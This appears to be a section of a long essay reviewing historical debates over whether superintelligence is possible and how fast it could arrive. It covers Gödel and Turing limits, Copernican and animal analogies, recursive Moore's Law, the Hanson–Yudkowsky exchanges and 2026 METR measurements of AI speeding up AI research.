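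Penrose thought mathematicians' mistakes were unimportant because mathematicians can correct them. Being able to correct mistakes does let a machine do more. It can guess that a program never stops, run it, and change the answer if it stops. Its final answer will always be right, though nobody can tell when an answer is final. But *Incompleteness for stably sound Turing machines* (2020) extends Gödel's theorem to reasoners of roughly this kind, and proves that no computable one can eventually get every arithmetic statement right. If humans could do so, they would have to be uncomputable, but there is no evidence that they can.

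Most of the list members who discussed the argument seem to have rejected it. When Bostrom described his poodles, he assumed that Penrose was wrong. In *Re: Personal goal system*, Mark Phillips (1999), who had read Lucas, denied that Gödel's theorem implies free will and counted humans among the systems that cannot always know what they will decide next. A commenter on the novelist Ken MacLeod's blog, *The Early Days of a Better Nation* (2008), objected that there was no evidence of quantum computation in the brain, and that quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can. The second point doesn't refute Penrose, who proposed new physics that no computer could simulate.

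Yudkowsky was more open to the idea. In January 1997, when a member wrote that a brain beyond a finite Turing machine would be "magic", he replied that minds might be uncomputable without being supernatural, and that mathematicians already had a theory of "oracle machines", which can solve the halting problem for Turing machines. He thought science could study uncomputable causes like any other part of physics. Clark answered that anything without a cause is random, and that randomness is the opposite of intelligence. But uncomputable does not mean random. A program's text and input completely determine whether it stops, even though no single method can find the answer for every program.

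Later that year Gregory Sullivan (not Damien) explained oracle machines to the list. An oracle machine writes down the description of any Turing machine and, at the next step, receives the answer to whether that machine would halt. It would be a real GlooP, but nobody knows how to build one. It would also have its own halting problem, because Turing's argument still works when H and D can both consult the oracle. If Penrose's physics exists and gives brains this power, people still could not settle every question about minds like theirs, and engineers might be able to use the same physics in a machine.

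### Wiedermann's hierarchy

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections to worrying about AI. The Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann gave this objection a mathematical form in "A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence" (2012). He modelled minds as systems that interact with their surroundings and keep changing. Since the changes need not follow any program, such systems can in theory do more than a Turing machine.

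Wiedermann arranged these systems in an infinite hierarchy and argued that human intelligence lies no higher than a level called Σ<sub>2</sub>. The halting problem is one level lower, because it is only the question of whether a program stops at some step. Σ<sub>2</sub> questions, such as whether a program runs forever on some input, have a second layer. The difficulty of some problems at this level grows faster than any computable function. Wiedermann concluded that even exponential growth in computing power would not produce superintelligence.

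This depends on defining superintelligence as a higher place in the hierarchy. A mind could far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and still be at the level of ordinary programs. Komodo, for example, is an ordinary program that plays chess better than Carlsen. Wiedermann's upper limit is also not evidence that people come close to it. A person answers only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and a program with a long enough table of answers could reproduce them all. The extra power of his systems would show only over an endless series of questions, and only if their surroundings supplied information that no program could compute.

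### One method and many cases

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop. This limit applies both to a person with a pencil and to a superintelligence on a digital computer, but one might still settle a thousand times as many cases as the other. If the better one finds a proof that some program never stops, the other can still check it line by line.

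Clark drew a much gloomier conclusion in 2024. He reasoned that since people can't predict whether the Goldbach machine will stop, they will never be able to predict how a superintelligent computer will treat them, and can only "hope for the best". That doesn't follow, because people can choose to build programs they are able to prove things about. Whether anyone can do this for a powerful AI is a separate and harder question.

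The Riemann hypothesis used to be in the same position as Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians knew how to write a program that would stop only if the hypothesis was false, but nobody could predict whether the program would stop. The proof of November 2026 showed that it never will.

Goldbach's conjecture itself was still open in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of it, according to the Chinese report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026). In this version, each of the two numbers in the sum must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, but need not be prime. For example, 20 is 8 plus 12, where 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. Alexander Mangerel had proved in 2024 that this works for all sufficiently large even numbers, but only assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis. Astra's proof covers every even number greater than 2 without that assumption.

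## The Copernican analogy and comparisons with animals

The limits that Turing and Gödel found apply equally to a person with a pencil and to a superintelligent program, so they can't show that one is superior to the other. People who expected minds far superior to ours relied more on history and on comparisons with animals. The historical argument was the Copernican one, that humans had lost their special place in astronomy and biology and so should not expect to hold one among possible minds.

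### Freud's three blows

The best-known list of such disappointments is in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, where Freud (1917) wrote that science had badly wounded humanity's self-love three times. The cosmological blow came in the sixteenth century, when Copernicus ended the illusion that the Earth's central position was a sign that it dominated the universe. The biological blow came from Darwin, who showed that humans descend from animals, after people had denied that animals could reason and had given themselves immortal souls. The psychological blow, which Freud thought was the most painful, came from psychoanalysis. Psychoanalysts had found that much of mental life is unconscious, so "the Ego is not master in its own house".

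Freud began the essay by saying that people resisted psychoanalysis because of their feelings, and he used the list of blows to explain why. He did not offer the first two blows as evidence for the third. Similarly, wounded pride might explain why somebody denies that incomprehensible minds are possible, but it doesn't show that such minds are possible.

Freud also borrowed the idea. Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* reports that the historian Gabriel Finkelstein traced it to the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who called Darwin "the Copernicus of the organic world" in 1882. In Freud's version, Darwin's discovery lowered humans, but du Bois-Reymond drew a much more flattering conclusion. He said that before Darwin, humans had stood quite apart from other living things, and that man now "took his proper place at the head of his brethren".

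Even Copernicus's blow to human pride is less clear than it sounds in Freud's account. Freud assumed that the centre of the universe was a place of honour, but Dante's *Inferno* places Satan there, stuck in ice.

### The bipedal ape

Members of the Extropians list used the idea without calling it "Copernican". The word does not appear in their July 1998 exchange about apes and Turing machines, or in the posts that Hanson selected from that September's debate. *Singularity* (Finney, 1998), from the September debate, compares humans with insects.

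Sullivan had told Leitl in July that putting the "bipedal ape" at the top was no more presumptuous than denying that GlooP exists. This is a good answer to the charge of presumption, because some scales do have a top, as speed does at the speed of light. But Turing-completeness is a limit on what machines can compute, and Sullivan still had to show that understanding has a limit at the same point.

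Leitl also had trouble believing in a superintelligence that he could understand to any meaningful extent. He wrote that if he could, either it would not be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. This makes incomprehensibility part of the definition. Sullivan noticed this and suggested that they might have different definitions. His own examples came from science fiction and included the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which run societies and chat with their human inhabitants.

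Sullivan's usage seems better. A superintelligence should be an excellent teacher, since explaining things is an intellectual task. Leitl could reply that even the best teacher cannot teach calculus to a dog, but that reply depends on how well the comparison between humans and dogs holds.

### Egan's limit

Greg Egan, who was on Sullivan's side, used the word "Copernican" ten years later. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford interviewed him in 2008 for the magazine *Aurealis* and posted an excerpt as *Interview with Greg Egan* (Blackford, 2009). Blackford asked about the blows science had dealt to human exceptionalism since Copernicus. Egan thought there was "a limit to this process of Copernican dethronement". He believed that humans had already crossed a threshold that put them on an equal footing with any other being that has mastered abstract reasoning.

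Egan illustrated this with two of his own computers, saying that his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga floppy held 880 kilobytes, so copying a 250-gigabyte hard disk, a common size in 2008, would take nearly 280,000 of them. Egan suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. He thought billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, but that we could understand it with enough patience "and a very large notebook".

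Egan only said he suspected this, and he was right to be careful, because the Amiga's universality doesn't establish what a mind can understand, only what the machine can compute. He was therefore answering one analogy with another, though his is more specific than the Copernican one because it identifies a threshold and includes a real example of machines that have crossed it.

When Blackford invited his readers to discuss the passage, one of them, wsinda, objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. But Egan's threshold was abstract reasoning, which earthworms lack. Harald Striepe's better objection was that conscious understanding requires modeling many things at once, which a single stream of small steps does not provide. Yudkowsky had said much the same to Corbin about ideas too large to hold in mind.

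A reader called That Guy Montag supported Egan with an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can't make sense of a way of thinking that nobody could translate into ours. If we can't translate any of an alien's signals, we have no grounds for calling them thoughts. This is a reasonable point about complete failures of translation, but we might translate enough of the aliens' talk to be sure they were thinking and still be unable to follow their mathematics.

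Another reader, D, wrote that Einstein had managed to explain his ideas to the rest of us, and that an alien only moderately smarter than Einstein could probably explain everything it knew to him. If every mind could explain all its ideas to a slightly weaker one, any idea could be passed down to us in stages. But it could then be passed down to dogs and earthworms too, so the chain must break in at least one place. Egan thought it broke below humans, while his opponents thought it also broke above us.

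D did not think the Turing argument mattered much, because a person's time is limited and a lot depends on the program. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was rated about 400 points higher. By the usual formula, Rybka would score about 91 points in 100 games against Chessmaster.

Readers on LessWrong also discussed the passage. One accepted the notebook but doubted that visiting aliens would wait a billion years while we studied it. Another imagined an ant with endless patience and a large surface for scent marks, and said that a human would have to decide what to tell the ant and might hold back some topics it wasn't ready for. Others said that the notebook made Egan's human into another Chinese room or, in *Greg Egan and the SIAI?*, that equal footing had not saved the Aztecs.

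As the ant example shows, Egan's story assumes that the aliens want to explain themselves. It would be much harder for people to work out an alien science by observing it from outside, even if they were capable of understanding all of it.

### Insects, chimpanzees and goldfish

Finney first posted his comparison with insects the day before Leitl and Sullivan's exchange. He began with the common view that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. On this view, insects understand nothing about us, so we would presumably understand nothing about posthumans. Finney pointed out that this is weak evidence, because insects probably don't understand anything and may not even be conscious. To make the comparison fair, he looked for something that insects do have, and chose a model of the world good enough to act on.

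By that standard, insects do fairly well with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside us without predicting anything else about our behaviour. Finney concluded that people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might be an example.

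This is one of the better animal comparisons because Finney asked what each creature can predict, instead of ranking the two. But he chose successful insects. In the 1870s, the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded. Within about thirty years it was extinct, probably because farmers had ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs. The locust's model of the world did not cover farming. The insects' models also evolved over many generations, as those with worse models died, and people meeting a superintelligence might not have that many chances.

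Vinge used his comparison to answer another list member, Michael Lorrey, who thought the Singularity was really a horizon. Lorrey reasoned that people would see further as they became more intelligent, so they would never reach it. On 19 September, Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone who became more than human. He kept the word "Singularity" because the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish". The human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technology, but he did not expect it to be flexible enough for this change.

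How much of a superintelligence's behaviour humans could understand depends greatly on whether we would be more like chimpanzees or goldfish beside it. Chimpanzees use tools, learn from each other and recognise themselves in mirrors, so if we were their equivalents, we might follow some of what a superintelligence did. Vinge gave no way to decide between the two animals. He acknowledged to Hanson that he had only an intuition, and no decisive argument, that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Mitchell Porter, another member, announced that weekend that he had settled the question by flipping a coin, with the result that superintelligences would be incomprehensible.

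Sullivan suggested that people had already built superintelligences in the form of companies. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that companies made things "our minds aren't big enough to grasp". This seems to contradict his universality claim, but he could say that an engineer with enough years could study every part of a 747 in turn. The aircraft is a useful example because nobody thinks it is beyond human understanding in principle, even though no one understands all of it at once.

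### Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, drew the animal comparison as a diagram. He wrote that in everyday life people picture a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein, because they deal only with other humans, and he called this view parochial. His own scale has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end and continues a long way to the right. He placed the last two very close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He argued that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart by intelligence, and that our descendants might not see much difference either.

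Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said it seemed wrong. He thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, partly because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. Yudkowsky thought the right-hand end belonged to things like a Jupiter Brain, a planet-sized computer he had read about at twelve. He admitted that this was generalising from fiction.

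Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky was measuring how much brain designs differ. If Hofstadter was thinking of what people achieve, he had a point, because a million village idiots would not have discovered general relativity. Yudkowsky's measure also causes a problem for his own diagram. Chimpanzees also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, in a brain about a third the size of ours, so his list of parts does not place them far from the village idiot.

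If chimpanzees are close to us in design but achieve far less, a small change in design can have enormous effects. Another small change could then produce a mind equally far above us. But the last change may have taken our ancestors over Egan's threshold, in which case the next one might bring only more speed and memory. The diagram can't show which is right because Yudkowsky drew the empty right-hand part of the line himself.

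According to a common version of the same argument in *How Smart Are Humans?*, the range of possible intelligence must be very wide because humans build computers and send things into space while animals can't. The paper then describes a scenario in which this argument would fail. A gap in achievement is not the same as a gap between individual minds, since a person who grew up alone in a forest could not build a computer either. Much of our lead over chimpanzees consists of knowledge that people have collected over thousands of years, which a superintelligence and humans could both use.

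Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted a unit for measuring intelligence. In *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, one recommended the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale of how much information a brain processes per second per kilogram. Humans score about 13 and the highest possible score is about 50, which would leave room for 37 orders of magnitude above us. Another reader objected that this measures information processing, not intelligence. For example, the iMac in Egan's comparison would score far higher than the Amiga, though both can compute the same things.

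Yudkowsky had stronger evidence that humans are nowhere near the limit in some respects. The brain has trillions of synapses, yet most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He thought evolution had adapted the brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and found it amazing that Einstein could do physics with it. This evidence makes it very likely that better minds are possible, which Sullivan and Egan never denied.

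### What the dethronements support

Copernicus and Darwin removed supposed differences in kind, first between the Earth and the other planets and then between humans and animals. Neither found a superior planet or species, and none of the three discoveries Freud listed revealed anything above humans. If that pattern continues, the next supposed difference in kind to disappear might be the one between humans and superintelligences. Believing that such minds have thoughts of a wholly different order brings back something like the old division between the Earth and the heavens.

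The Copernican analogy can also support Egan's view. Once astronomers had accepted that the Earth was a planet, physicists could use the same laws to explain a falling apple and the orbit of the Moon. Egan similarly expected a single "basic set of general-purpose tools" to underlie all reasoning.

Darwin held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is one of degree, but Egan and Sullivan needed a threshold with humans on one side and dogs on the other. Gradual change can cross a threshold, as when heated water boils, and dropping a single rule turns BlooP into FlooP. Egan and Sullivan still had to say what the threshold was and give evidence that only humans had crossed it. The best candidate in these debates is Aaronson's suggestion, the ability to take in an arbitrary program.

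The list of blows is also selective, since people put discoveries on it because they were humbling. Around 1900, the astronomer Percival Lowell argued that intelligent beings had built canals on Mars. Someone who disliked thinking of the Earth as special would have found this plausible, but there were no canals. A fair record would include such cases. The genuine discoveries depended on measurements, since nobody could have identified the right model through humility alone. In *Terence Tao*, Patel told Tao that the ancient Athenians rejected a moving Earth because the stars would then appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them do so. The stars do shift, but by so little that astronomers first measured it in 1838. Tao added that Copernicus's model was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's, and that it took Kepler to make it better.

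Some people turn the Copernican idea into a rule of probability, that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. The Extropians knew this rule from the Doomsday argument. Finney summarised it in a message quoted by Hanson (1996) in *Midpoint of history?*, saying that a person chosen at random will probably be average in most ways, including when he lives in human history. Finney wondered whether this made sense to people.

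In *The Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (1997) explained the reasoning with two urns. In the usual version, one urn holds ten numbered balls and the other holds a million. If you pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7, the odds are 100,000 to 1 that you picked the small urn, because the chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. Now suppose the balls are people, numbered in order of birth. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If trillions of trillions are still to come, we are among the very first, so by this reasoning a much shorter human future is more likely. Bostrom therefore called the argument "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view".

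Whatever its merits, this rule is awkward to invoke for anyone who expects a Singularity, because believing that superintelligence will arrive within a few decades means believing that we live at a very unusual time. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, stated the rule fairly, with the example that someone who takes up a new fashion shouldn't assume that they are among the first, but found the argument unpersuasive. More recently, the writer Freddie deBoer used a "temporal Copernican principle" to argue that people should not expect a singularity or an apocalypse, a view that *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* disputes.

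The rule is even harder to apply to minds, because nobody knows which group to draw from and there is no obvious way to pick a possible mind at random. Applied to the species on Earth, the rule would wrongly suggest that humans are not the only species that writes.

A more convincing argument for the same conclusion depends on timing. According to the LessWrong discussion *why do people think humans are stupid*, people built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as the smartest of them could. We are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence a civilisation requires, like the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach or the first dinosaur that used primitive wings to jump a little further. Later animals became much better at breathing air and flying.

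This argument has a mechanism behind it and doesn't rely on anyone's pride. It makes it likely that intelligence can go far beyond ours. But it is compatible with Egan's view, because a species could have crossed a threshold only barely. The first universal computers were also close to the worst machines that could be universal, with tiny memories and constant breakdowns, yet given more tape they could have computed anything that a modern machine can.

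In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch attacked the "Principle of Mediocrity", the idea that "there is nothing significant about humans in the cosmic scheme of things". *Less Wrong 02*, a newsletter by a reader who had taken the principle for granted, quotes his reply to Stephen Hawking, who had called humans a chemical scum on a typical planet. Deutsch answered that a typical place in the universe is cold, dark and almost completely empty, so the Earth and its scum are not typical. The newsletter adds that ordinary atoms make up only about 5% of what the universe contains.

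Deutsch was right that humans are physically unusual, but rarity doesn't imply importance, and neither rarity nor importance has much to do with the limits of understanding. His more relevant claim, in the same book, is that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. This is close to the universality claim and needs its own support, because the failure of the mediocrity principle only removes one reason to doubt it.

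### Two Copernican views from 2026

Two papers published within weeks of each other in early 2026 apply the Copernican analogy to present-day AI and draw different lessons from it. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) ask how people should respond if AI comes to match or exceed experts in all practical respects. They propose "a cognitive analogue of the Copernican revolution". Human intelligence used to be the centre of the cognitive universe, they argue, but people are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence and don't need to decide which one is the centre. People can still care most about their own, just as they care more about the Earth than about Mars. Klowden and Tao reject the idea that human thought has some special quality that no machine could ever reproduce, because the list of such qualities keeps shrinking, and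 they also reject the idea that human contributions will no longer matter.

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, add a fourth item to Freud's list, in which Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the top of the animal kingdom, and Freud from full control of their own minds. They argue that AI now displaces humans from "the apex of intelligence". Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins in hours where people needed months or years, and AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players. They conclude that people should base their dignity on qualities such as ethical responsibility and cooperation rather than on being the cleverest.

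A universe without a centre has no central position to fill, but if humans have lost the top position, something else may take it. Cambria and colleagues do not say that AI has done so. They avoid claims of broad "cognitive superiority" and describe strong performance on particular tasks. They expect people and AI to work together in the near future, but say it is unclear how, or whether, this will work in the much longer term.

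The comparison with planets is more comforting than it should be. Space has no centre, but Jupiter has 318 times the mass of the Earth, and one intelligence could likewise be far greater than another. Klowden and Tao point out that chess is still popular decades after computers overtook the best players, but people play because they enjoy it, not because they can help computers play better.

Neither paper supports the strong Singularity. Both are mainly about what AI can do and how people should value themselves, and a machine can outperform people at a task without having thoughts that people could never follow. Klowden and Tao do say that if people hand over their thinking to machines as quickly as possible, their own abilities may decline until they can no longer monitor or understand what the machines do. This loss of skill could happen even if Sullivan and Egan were right about what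 humans can understand in principle.

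## Growth rates as evidence about speed

The arguments from Turing machines, Copernicus and goldfish were about how far a superintelligence might surpass people, but they left open how quickly one might arrive. Debaters could use the measurable growth rates of computer chips, populations and economies as evidence about speed.

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment in writing on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, most of them familiar names from the Extropians list, including Bostrom, More, Nielsen, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Those who were invited but didn't comment included Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the economists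 Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. Vinge replied to each commenter, and the discussion then moved to the list, where anyone could join in for two weeks.

Bostrom pointed out in his comment that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. Vinge answered that very fast progress was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. On the list, he reduced his idea to two points, neither of which included a speed. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of "another few years" of technical progress, and once it existed, progress would be qualitatively harder to understand than in the past.

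Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People on the lists called it hard if it was very fast and soft if it was gradual. Vinge admitted that it was foolish to bet, but he ranked a very hard takeoff, starting in networks of many small processors, as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The gradual enhancement of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one global organism.

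For the second outcome, Vinge had suggested a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Vinge's rule, the effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in chips would produce only steady progress in what computers could do. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he gave no way to measure effectiveness.

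Hanson gave up on 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed Vinge had a specific concept in mind, but now thought he just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He also complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about speed. The complaint was mostly fair. Vinge had offered a mechanism by arguing that computers can run simulations faster than brains can, but he gave no numerical estimate, so no record of past growth could count as evidence against his view.

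### Recursive Moore's Law

Hanson called a calculation in Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the calculation, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years until computers as capable as humans take over the research. The computers' first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year.

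| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 years 9 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 times |

The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4 without reaching it, so the speed passes any given limit before four years are up. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of 4/(4 − *t*). Ordinary exponential growth never passes every limit in a finite time. With a doubling every two years, computers would be only four times faster after four years.

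The calculation assumes that research speeds up in proportion to computer speed, and that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings last 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every doubling lasts two years, as in ordinary Moore's Law. If the work grows faster than that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

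Research also can't speed up as much as computers do if part of it doesn't depend on how fast researchers think. In his comment, More wrote that superfast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If building and testing a new chip took three months however fast its designers thought, no doubling could take less than three months. Computers would improve much faster than under Moore's Law, but their speed would never become infinite.

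### Hanson's objections

Hanson compared these ideas with the historical record and saw two problems for any theory that ties progress to the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Growth accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but the growth rate did not change much.

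Finney, who reposted his comparison between humans and insects during the same discussion, replied that the world might not yet have enough computing power for it to matter. Hanson said that if total computing power did determine growth, the economy would double about every two years. This would be startling, since the world economy now takes about twenty years to double, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

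He also couldn't tell whose thinking was supposed to drive recursive Moore's Law. If it was everyone's, hardware should have improved faster as the world's population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and the doubling time had not fallen to match. If it was only computer designers', hiring twice as many of them should halve the doubling time, which he did not expect. He asked whether anyone had figures.

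In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that means each took about 14% more effort than the last. Hanson was therefore right that the work gets harder, but 14% is far less than the 100% that would cancel out a doubling of speed. If nothing else held the research back, recursive Moore's Law would still reach infinity in under five years.

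The real increase in difficulty must be greater than 14%, because counting researchers leaves out the help they got from better computers. Sullivan had already objected in 1998 to Yudkowsky's description of chip designers as "constant, unenhanced minds", because they used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. The feedback Yudkowsky described had been running for decades and had produced steady exponential growth. Sullivan expected computers to take over more of the work but did not see why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

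Hanson's comment on Vinge also distinguishes a one-time jump in the size of the economy from continued faster growth. If thinking becomes faster or cheaper once, many products become cheaper to make and the economy jumps to a higher level, but it will not necessarily keep growing faster afterward. That would require improvements to keep coming at an increasing rate.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied the same day that recursive Moore's Law was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He agreed that it was implausible as an actual scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. But he thought it was too pessimistic because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

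Positive feedback alone does not produce an explosion. Interest in a savings account earns more interest, but the balance only grows exponentially. Yudkowsky did not rely on growth rates when he explained why he believed in the Singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought that with a Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a human brain, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He never got a Manhattan Project, so the forecast was never tested, but a reader in 1998 had little reason to believe it.

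Yudkowsky gave a more careful model in *Singularity Analysis*, which he wrote in answer to More. The model relates an AI's intelligence to its power (its hardware) and its efficiency (how well its code uses that hardware). A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. If each gain leads to another half as large, an initial gain of 10 points adds up to 20 and the process stops, which he called a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process continues, and he called the point where this begins the "Transcend Point".

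This model allows for both an explosion and a stall, so it can't show which will happen. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote several times that More could be right to doubt a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He himself guessed that an AI would get stuck below the human level, then break through and pass it rapidly. He thought that, at worst, an AI might stay at the human level for ten years.

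### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this again on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson started from the two largest accelerations in economic history, which came with farming and with industry. He thought machine intelligence might cause a third, after which the world economy would double in months or even weeks, but he expected many companies and countries to share the gains. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might overtake the rest of the world in weeks or hours. He considered economic history a poor guide because human brains had made all the past improvements without changing themselves, while an AI that rewrote its own code would become better at making further improvements.

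So even Hanson, the sceptic, expected growth that most economists would find incredible. He had only two earlier jumps in the growth rate to extrapolate from, and Yudkowsky was describing a process that had never happened.

### METR's measurements

Neither man had any measurements of AI speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published some in November 2026. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies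 are included. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the share was below half, because a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computers for their experiments. He modelled software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, doubling the rate of progress requires about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles.

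A similar model suggests that recursive Moore's Law makes research speed up far too easily. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Software improvements depend on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

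In Yudkowsky's calculation, researchers who worked ten times faster would make progress ten times faster, rather than twice as fast. But Cotra's tenfold figure depends on the formula she assumed, so it can't confirm that formula. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which agrees with her estimate, though people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them.

METR's other report measured the length of the tasks that AI can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate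 horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

METR's time horizon grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours, or about five doublings, in about 20 months. If the first doubling had taken seven months and each later one half as long as the one before, the horizon would have become infinite after 14 months. Progress so far looks like exponential growth that has sped up, not like recursive Moore's Law. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and Yudkowsky's scenario begins when machines do all the research.

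The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected. An error that grows with the length of the task would matter more. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

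Growth can also speed up for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI found that several measures of progress accelerated around the time in 2024 when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. A new training method can raise the growth rate once without making further increases more likely.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR mostly measured tasks whose answers a computer can check, but research also requires judgment about what is worth trying. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models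 complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If AI cannot do the part of research that needs judgment, that part will limit the speed of research, like the three months of chip testing.

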